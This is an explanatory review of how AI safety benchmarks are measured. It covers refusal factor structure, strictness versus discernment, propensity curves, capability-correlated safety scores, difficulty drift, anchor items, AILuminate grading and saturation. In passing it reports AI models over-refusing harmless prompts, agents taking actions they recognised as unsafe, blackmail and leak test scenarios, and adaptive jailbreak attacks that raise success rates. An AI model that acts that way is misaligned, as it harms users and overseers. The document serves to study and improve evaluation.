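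Averaging the three benchmarks partly cancels their signals, because refusals lower the score on OR-Bench-Hard and raise it on the other two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a ranking based on 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of only 0.79 with the ranking by that average. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusals raised the score on all three benchmarks, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to estimate from a few items, but it shows only how strict a model is.

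It is fairly certain that one factor is too few, but much less certain that three is right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. One version of a standard test for the number of factors keeps three, and another keeps two. When they fitted the factors directly to individual items, a criterion that penalises complexity favoured two. They also describe the factors' names as summaries, and the names do look loose. Do-Not-Answer is a collection of harmful requests, yet it falls under "truthfulness". AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade responses by matching text, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect this grading method.

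Even a single benchmark can mix several scales. Stewart and colleagues used IRT to predict held-out results on HarmBench, with either one scale or separate scales for plain requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Using three scales gave about a fifth less prediction error than the best one-scale version. The copyright requests stood out most, probably because reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. But even after the researchers removed those requests, two scales gave about 5% less error than one.

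Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a study of harmful requests in ten languages. On the MultiJail benchmark, the strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the next, and they conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. On another benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, barely above their minimum of 3 for treating a test as one scale. Their 61 test-takers were also only 16 underlying models run with different settings, which weakens the evidence.

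The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Stewart's scales for plain and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. One scale is a reasonable approximation for harmful requests on different subjects. It works much less well when the set includes copyrighted text, and it fails when the set includes harmless prompts.

### Strictness and discernment

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal has a simple explanation. Imagine that a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses every prompt above some threshold. Harmless prompts average 0, harmful ones average higher, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These are three such models:

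| | Average suspicion of harmful prompts | Threshold | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Model E | 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| Model F | 4 | 2 | 98% | 2% |

E is D with a lower threshold for refusal, so it refuses more harmful prompts but also refuses half of the harmless ones. F is better than D at telling the two kinds apart, so it refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. A benchmark made up only of harmful prompts would give E and F the same score.

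Researchers can move something like this threshold inside a real model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that strengthened internal patterns of activity associated with refusing. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between the two rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed at higher ones.

Between models, however, the trade-off is not fixed. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. These are four of their results on OR-Bench:

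| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek appear to have different thresholds. Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both, which different thresholds alone can't explain.

With 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the difference from Fonseca Rivera's result is unlikely to be due to chance and probably comes from the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas used OR-Bench's ordinary prompts, many of which a decent model can recognise as harmless. The hard subset consists of prompts that strong models mistook for harmful ones. When a model can't tell the two kinds apart, its threshold for refusing determines how often it refuses both. If this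 explanation is right, sorting by difficulty makes the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones look more unavoidable than it is in ordinary use.

### Tendencies with a right amount

More ability never lowers a model's score on a capability test, but too much caution can be as bad as too little. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that many tendencies have an ideal level that depends on the task, and that the standard IRT curve cannot represent this because it only rises.

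One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot, so only a model in the middle makes the best choice. Their formula multiplies two logistic curves:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item. The curve containing $b_l$ lowers the chance of success towards zero when the tendency is too weak, and the curve containing $b_u$ does the same when the tendency is too strong. The steepness is $a$, which the researchers increase for narrow ranges, and $A$ scales the result so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the range.

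They place the limits for the gamble at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a starting steepness of 1, which the adjustment for width raises to about 1.65, the formula gives:

| Risk aversion | Chance of the best choice |
|---|---|
| −5 | 4% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 4% |

If the upper limit $b_u$ is set to infinity, no amount of the tendency is too much and the formula becomes the ordinary IRT curve. That suits HarmBench, where a model can't lose points by being too cautious. Only the upper limit matters on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model loses points only by being too cautious. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller probably has both limits, because the best response gives the dose with suitable warnings. An item can therefore be hard because its range is narrow, or because the range lies above or below where most models are. A single difficulty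 value for each item can't show whether the range is above or below.

To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to lean one way or the other, in steps from −3 to +3, on four tendencies: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the method's estimates correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. Most of the exceptions involved introversion.

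The researchers also tested whether information about tendencies helps predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a predictor on the 18 demand ratings devised by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, then added ratings of the tendencies each question calls for. They scored the predictor by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the tendency ratings raised the score from about 0.68 to 0.69 or 0.70 on questions designed to reward admitting ignorance. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark and close to zero when it had.

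These small gains show that tendencies carry some information that abilities lack. They don't show that the two-sided curve beats standard IRT, because the predictor was a general-purpose program that did not use the curve. None of the four tendencies was a willingness to help with harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring a general set of tendencies with the same formula, which would make results on different tests easier to compare.

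### Whether a hard safety tier measures skill

A more capable model may do better on hard safety items, for example by recognizing more disguised harmful requests, without becoming any less likely to comply with requests it recognizes as harmful.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety scores followed capability in an earlier generation of models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models looked safer:

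| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability very closely. A developer could have raised its scores on both by training a bigger model and then advertised the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more exposed to it than tests of tendencies, but warn against assuming so without measuring the correlation.

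Newer correlations with capability vary widely. The one in *PropensityBench* was very weak, but *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between a capability index and a general factor in its test of 37 behaviours, such as deception, manipulation and accepting correction. That factor explained 60% of the variation among 24 models, which is the best evidence for a single scale of good behaviour. But about half of the factor's own variation is shared with capability, and the same language model graded every response, which could make unrelated behaviours look more alike.

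The answer also depends on what the model has to do. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Accuracy at judging whether records of agents' actions were dangerous correlated at 0.71 with a general-knowledge test. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios correlated at −0.44 with a measure of knowledge across 21 models, but at only −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. Two of the safety benchmarks correlated at −0.64 in the first seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when the group grew to 18. Other correlations from a couple of dozen models, including Petrova and Burden's, could easily shift as more models are added.

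A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks with several steps, and its main score counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science, scored as the safest on AgentHarm. The score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed.

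Designers can check for these problems by correlating models' scores on each tier with their capability. If the correlation were 0.1 on the standard tier and 0.7 on the hard tier, most of what the hard tier added would probably be a measure of capability.

### Safe conduct that takes skill

A hard tier can measure skill and still be a good test of safety. Someone who asks how to come off a sedative may be in danger if they stop suddenly. Refusing to discuss it leaves them no safer, and a good answer requires medical knowledge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a broader move from equating safety with refusal to asking whether an answer is also helpful. By this standard, a valid test should show some correlation with capability.

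In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) built training examples around situations where neither blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness is enough, such as managing withdrawal from a medicine or handling a risky software update. They trained two models with the same amount of computation, but replaced 5% of one model's training data with these examples. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the replacement examples were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

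Safety scores can therefore rise without the extra computation that usually makes models more capable. The spread from health to other subjects also suggests that scores on many tests depend on a shared tendency. Yet Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between scores on different alignment tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. One kind of training can raise many scores at once even if the finished models differ in too many other ways to be ranked on one scale.

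Testers can partly separate skill from tendency by using an item twice, first asking the model whether an action is dangerous and then giving it the chance to take that action. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Making those agents better at spotting danger would not fix the problem. Results from a hard tier would reveal much more about a model's tendencies if the tier left out items the model misunderstood and kept only those whose danger it can identify when asked.

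## Whether items that were hard for past models stay hard

When a new model passes a set of items that defeated older ones, its developer will usually want to conclude that the new model is safer. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Past models failed these items.
2. The items are hard in themselves, and did not just happen to match those models' weaknesses.
3. The new model passes them.
4. So the new model is safer in general.

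Steps 1 and 3 are test results, but step 2 is an assumption that the conclusion depends on. A similar argument appears in dangerous-capability testing, where passing tasks that were too hard for earlier models counts as evidence that a model is more dangerous in general.

### What invariance requires

The property that step 2 needs is called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a standard definition:

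$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the trait the test is meant to measure, $g$ is the test-taker's group, and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If the groups are generations of AI models, a 2024 model and a 2026 model that are equally safe in general should be equally likely to pass an item.

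In item response theory (IRT), invariance means that difficulties keep their order and spacing from one population to the next. The numbers themselves can change, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. If $b$ is an item's difficulty for older models and $b'$ its difficulty for newer ones, invariance requires that

$$b' = Ab + B$$

with the same positive $A$ and the same $B$ for every item. Three items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 3 could become −2, −1 and 1, since each has moved down by 2. If they became −2, −1 and −4, the hardest item would now be the easiest. That is difficulty drift, a change in an item's difficulty relative to the others.

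If every item gets easier by the same amount, the results are the same as if the models had become safer. IRT therefore can't distinguish a general improvement from training that covered every item in the test.

### Training on one family of items

Suppose a refusal benchmark has 50 prompts that hide a harmful request in a role-play and 50 that plead over many messages. Older models have an ability of 0, all 100 items have a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and so these models respond safely to 12% of each kind. A developer then trains a new model on thousands of role-plays and none of the pleading. These are the results:

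| | Role-play | Pleading | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| New model | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| What the old difficulties imply for a model that passes 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score on the whole benchmark gives the new model an ability of 2, up from 0. A user who pleads will succeed as often as before, even though the increase looks like a substantial gain in safety. If the benchmark had contained only the role-plays, the model's ability would have been 4, and anyone who trusted the old difficulties would expect it to resist 88% of the pleading too. Recalibrating on models like the new one would make the difficulty of the role-plays 4 units lower than that of the pleading, although the two kinds were originally equally difficult.

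The effects of training are not always this narrow. In the OpenAI experiment on beneficial behaviour, the gains from examples about health spread to other subjects. However, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that training helped much less on items that were much easier or much harder than the training data. A developer who trains mostly on hard items may therefore narrow the difficulty gap between hard and easy items, even if all the items are of the same kind.

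Attacks on models also suggest that an item's difficulty depends partly on how it matches the model being tested. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper on MLCommons' current safety benchmark, describes an early study by the company PRISM Eval, which automatically adjusted attacks to suit a model. Fewer than five rounds of adjustment raised the attacks' success rate from 8% to 78%, and techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others.

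### How much difficulties move

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of drift over time, using ARC, a set of school science questions. They calibrated the items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and gave adaptive tests to 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from 0.084–0.117 to 0.126–0.162, depending on when the test stopped. The error in predicting a model's full score rose from about 3.3 percentage points to 4.5. These moderate increases suggest that a calibration can remain useful for later models. But the test may miss some drift because it measures error against an ability estimate from the full set of items. If that estimate also uses the old difficulties, an error common to both would not show.

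*RIDE* (2025) reports even greater stability. It calibrated 2,000 mathematics items on 35 models, then recalibrated them after adding up to five more models, and the order of the items hardly changed. This was almost bound to happen, because the original 35 models still supplied at least seven-eighths of the data. Testing for drift would require calibrating on the old and new models separately.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures an item's difficulty by the average score that models get on it, and finds that many items in one benchmark no longer challenge 72 models released after June 2024. Average scores alone don't show whether those items became easier relative to others or the newer models are better at everything.

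Other comparisons between groups of models give mixed results, but two show that difficulty does not depend only on the model used to set it. *NOLLI* (2026) tuned its English and Korean puzzles so that one model, Gemini 3 Flash, would solve 65% to 85% of the easy ones and 15% to 35% of the hard ones. Across 15 models, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and puzzle type. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) accepted tasks after testing them on Claude models, and the newer of two OpenAI models did better on those tasks, with GPT-5.5 passing 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passing 60.5%.

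*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It calibrated items on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other families. A fixed selection of the best-looking items ranked the three perfectly on five of nine measures, but in roughly reverse order on both measures for TruthfulQA. With only three models, getting two of the three pairs wrong is enough to cause this, so the reversal is more a reason for caution than firm evidence. Still, TruthfulQA was the closest of these datasets to safety, and nothing in the results themselves showed that the ranking had failed.

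Psychometricians say an item shows differential item functioning when it behaves differently in two groups whose members are equally able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* looks for this between language versions of the same benchmarks, and researchers could look for it between generations of models in the same way.

Most of this evidence comes from capability tests. For refusal benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues chose their held-out models at random, so the calibration models were as recent as the ones tested. Nobody seems to have calibrated a refusal benchmark on one generation of models and checked its difficulties on the next. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes even the search for items that favour particular model families as early-stage. Difficulties probably drift more on refusal benchmarks than on school science tests, because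 developers find out which attacks work and train against those attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks made for older models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test with this problem. OpenAI had attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, write prompts to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. It then used a fixed set of these prompts, on biology, violence and cybersecurity, to measure how often three models refused to give unsafe help. It tested the models without the additional safeguards that protect its products. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. OpenAI writes that it expected the older models' lower rates because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

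High refusal rates on these prompts could mean that Astra had trained on similar ones. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts in each evaluation from a held-out attacker, which it had not used to produce training data. If Astra does about as well on that half, its resistance extends beyond the style of the attackers it trained against. This check works only if the two halves are reported separately. Refusal rates of 99% against familiar attackers and 80% against the held-out one would average 89.5%, which looks good but doesn't show that the held-out attacker succeeded 20 times as often.

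The held-out attacker deals with training, but not with the choice of target. Its prompts were also meant for earlier models, so they may exploit weaknesses that Astra doesn't share, while Astra may have weaknesses of its own that no prompt in the set looks for. Separating these effects would require attacks written against each model, with the same effort, and tested on both. The results might look like these invented ones:

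| | Attacks written against Sol | Attacks written against Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sol refuses | 60% | 85% |
| Astra refuses | 95% | 70% |

Astra leads Sol by 35 points on attacks written against Sol, and by 10 points when each model is tested on attacks written against that model. Astra is still safer in this example, but a fixed set of old attacks makes the improvement look three and a half times as large.

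OpenAI's other jailbreak evaluation comes closer to the fairer comparison. Its attackers converse with the model and change their strategy based on its answers, so each model faces attacks adapted to it. A model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. This standard is severe because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would get through 100 of them only 37% of the time. Astra again did better than earlier models, against held-out attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the result on the fixed set, although the attackers came from OpenAI's own earlier testing and may still have habits learned on older models.

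The fixed set is most useful for checking whether old attacks have started working again. A failure would be informative no matter how difficult the prompt was, because an attacker could use the same prompt.

### How quickly Humanity's Last Exam became easier

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert questions in many academic subjects. Its designers chose questions that leading models had failed. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the test in January 2025, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Twenty-two months later, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

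Tools account for only part of the rise. A web summary of an earlier Anthropic evaluation, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. Because a model with web search could find the answers online, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the test and had another model check the transcripts for leaked answers. Safeguards can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, then a record, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, despite refusing 9% of the questions.

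If models had improved by the same amount on all hard academic questions, the score would have risen just as far and the questions would have kept the same order of difficulty. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the questions drifted, but it does show that a description such as "questions that the best models can't answer" needs a date. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) handles this well. It keeps questions that at least one of seven models failed, publishes the list of models and the date, and describes the resulting difficulty as a fact about those models on that date.

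Some questions on Humanity's Last Exam may stay hard forever because their reference answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that, in a close review of 99 of the physics questions, 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. The exam's own paper cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse that, according to its title, found about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

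If 16% of a test's questions had wrong answers in the key, and models were always marked wrong on them, those questions would make up 17% of a model's failures at a score of 8% and 62% at a score of 74.2%. As scores rise, the items that still look hard are more likely to be mistakes, as also happens when filtering by a more accurate model.

### Anchor items and recalibration

Testing organisations have dealt with drift in human exams for decades, commonly by repeating some items, called anchors, in each version of a test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends this method for AI leaderboards. The analyst holds the anchors' difficulties constant, so a change in results on them counts as a change in ability, and then places the new items on the same scale.

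A small example shows both how this works and how it can fail. A researcher calibrates four anchors on older models, and again on newer ones. In each calibration, the average model has an ability of 0:

| Anchor | Difficulty for older models | Difficulty for newer models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |

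Three anchors all indicate that the newer models are 1.5 units better on average. Anchor 4 has changed by much more, perhaps because it leaked into training data. Averaging all four changes would give a gain of 2.4 units, so a careful analyst discounts anchor 4 and uses 1.5. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) automates a more elaborate version of this. It looks for the shift and stretch that best line up the anchors' old and new curves, gives more weight to anchors with more responses, and leaves out those with unstable estimates.

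All such methods rely on most of the anchors keeping their difficulty. If developers had trained on three of the four, the one untouched item would look like the outlier, and the analyst would discard the only reliable anchor. Anchors for a safety test should therefore be secret and cover different kinds of attack, so that training against one kind won't change the difficulty of most of them at once. The choice of anchors can also favour certain developers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) guards against this in a related problem by splitting the models' owners into two halves and using each half's results to choose the items for the other.

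Testers can also watch for drift between calibrations. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026), which deals with exams, suggests using CUSUM, a running total of an item's small departures from its expected difficulty. A slow change in one direction eventually triggers an alarm, even if no single result looks odd. On a refusal benchmark, a sudden drop in the difficulty of one family of prompts would suggest that developers had started training on it.

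Recalibration, the other main remedy, re-estimates difficulties using current models. This keeps the tiers meaningful for those models, but new scores can't be compared with old ones unless anchors connect the two. *NOLLI* freezes its tiers within each version and treats any recalibration as a new version. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* instead extends the old scale. When a model is too safe or too unsafe for the existing anchors to locate it precisely, the paper's method generates new items near the model's level and links them to the scale. This supplies suitable items, but any drift in the anchors carries over to them.

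Two versions of a test can be linked through models that took both, instead of through shared items. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined seven AI systems that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. If one system's horizon was twice as long as another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Multiplying the old horizons by a constant would therefore not convert them correctly, and a trend would look about a fifth faster on the new version. With only seven systems, this estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%. By the paper's estimate, testers would need roughly 23 to 31 systems in common to detect a 10% difference in how fast the trend looks.

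### Linking whole benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, extends linking to entire benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the two-parameter IRT curve with a benchmark in place of an item:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

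The index can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models connect the benchmarks. Suppose an old model scored 40% on an old benchmark and a new model scored 60% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new. The log-odds of its two scores differ by about 3.04, and dividing that by the slope shows that the new benchmark is about 30.4 points harder. The old model is about 4.1 points below the old benchmark's difficulty and the new model is about 4.1 points above the new benchmark's, so the new model is about 39 points ahead of the old one.

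Suppose the connecting model's developer had trained it on the old benchmark, and that it would otherwise have scored 70%. The true gap between the old and new models would be about 25 points, so the one inflated score would have added nearly 14 points, or two-thirds of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The real index has many connecting models, so one bad score matters much less. But if most developers trained on a benchmark after its release, the error would not average out, because the index gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all generations of models.

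Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capability. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The researchers also think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores fall on the flat part of the curve, where a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look much the same. A benchmark's difficulty at release is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay hard.

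Known errors in a test also need correcting before the test is added to the scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that 43% of the problems in tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath had errors, as did 40% of those in tier 4. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%.

A similar index could track dangerous capabilities, and Cybench is already among the 41 benchmarks. An index for refusal would be harder to build because it would need at least two scales. A model that refuses more readily tends to do better on harmful requests but worse on harmless ones that look harmful. Even for capabilities, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four scales instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

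### Grades that depend on a reference model

MLCommons takes a simpler approach in AILuminate, the successor to its early safety benchmark. It doesn't estimate the difficulty of its items at all, but compares each system with a reference that answers the same ones. If $S$ is the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's rules, the grade depends on

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

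*AILuminate* sets these boundaries:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of 0.5 or less |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

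While designing the early version, Vidgen and colleagues also considered fixed cutoffs and ranking systems against each other. Fixed cutoffs are easy to understand, but the team saw little evidence on where to set them. Ranking would give a safe system a bad grade if the rest were safer still. A reference lets the cutoff vary with the type of harm. In that version, the reference gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of items about weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% of items about sex-related crimes. A system with a rate of 1.5% in both categories would have been graded high risk on weapons of mass destruction, at five times the reference rate, and moderate-low risk on sex-related crimes, at half the reference rate.

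The ratio also cancels some changes in difficulty. If a new set of prompts doubles every system's rate of violations, the relative grades stay the same, so they can't show that the rate has doubled. The changes cancel only if the new prompts raise the system's rate and the reference's rate in the same proportion, which is the invariance assumption again.

A change of reference can alter the grade of a system that hasn't changed at all. Take one with violations in 2% of its responses:

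| Reference's violation rate | $S^*$ | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.44 | Very Good |
| 2.0% | 1.00 | Good |
| 1.2% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 0.6% | 3.33 | Poor |

MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time and intends this to raise the standard for everyone. But the rule also allows the standard to fall. Because the reference is the worse of the two best small open systems, both automatically earn "Good" or better, however many violations they have. If developers of small open models became careless, another company's system could rise from "Good" to "Very Good" without improving.

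The fixed cutoff for "Excellent" would also fit badly with the other grades if the references became very safe. If the reference's rate were 0.05%, a system at 0.10% would be graded "Excellent", but one at 0.11% would be graded "Fair" because its rate is 2.2 times the reference's. The technical paper describes a rate of 0.1% as much better than systems achieved at the time, so this was not yet a practical problem.

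MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* ties every official score to a particular release and says prompts will need replacing over time. The organisation keeps 12,000 prompts per language secret for official tests, and warns developers not to train on the 12,000 public practice prompts because this could improve the score without making the system much safer. Under its rules, developers who publish results from a retired version must label them obsolete. A buyer comparing grades from two releases should look for the violation rates of both the system and the reference. MLCommons could make the comparison much easier by running the old reference system, unchanged, on each new release, since the change in its score would show how much harder the prompts had become for that system.

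## When a test stops separating models and a harder one replaces it

Recalibration keeps an old test usable, but a developer may instead replace a test once its models pass nearly all of it. The first scores on the new test are usually much lower than the last scores on the old one, so a chart that joined the two would make models look less safe from the day the test changed. To work out how much models have improved, a reader needs to know why the old test stopped separating them and which models were tested on both.

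### Why the leading scores converge

A benchmark can saturate, or stop distinguishing the leading models, for three reasons:

- The models have solved the task, and there is nothing left for the test to measure.
- The models are bunched below the ceiling. They still fail a fair share of the items, but at about the same rate, because they have similar weaknesses or because the test is too small to show the differences.
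- The remaining failures are faults in the test, such as wrong labels or mistakes by the grader.

Suppose five models each pass 97% of a refusal benchmark. The 3% they fail may be harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, in which case the models made no mistakes. If the labels are right, every model will help with some harmful requests. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the failures to find out which is true.

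Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reserve the word "saturation" for cases where the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and also score close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, the benchmark has "stagnated", and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The researchers admit that the two cases are hard to tell apart because the ceiling is usually unknown. Their example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose scores levelled off partly because many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

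### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also propose a number for how saturated a benchmark is. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance alone might produce. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores and $n$ is the number of items, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

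The index $S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. A benchmark counts as highly saturated at 0.7 or above and very highly saturated at 0.9 or above. The standard error used here has $\sqrt{n}$ in the denominator where an ordinary one has $n$. The researchers chose $\sqrt{n}$ because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never look saturated.

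These are three invented benchmarks with 400 items each:

| Best model | Fifth-best model | Index | Index with the ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 42% | 40% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The second benchmark gets the highest index even though its best model fails more than half of the items. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. The index therefore measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other and can't show whether those models have solved the task.

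The last column shows how much depends on using $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the full number of items, $n$. With 400 items, this makes the standard error about 4.5 times as large as usual. A benchmark can then count as highly saturated even when its first and fifth models are 2.7 ordinary standard errors apart, which most statisticians would call a clear difference. When the researchers used $n$ instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

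That matters for their main result, that 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Another reasonable definition could give quite a different count, but the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those released in the past two years (42.9%), though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test items private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for any given gap when $n$ is larger.

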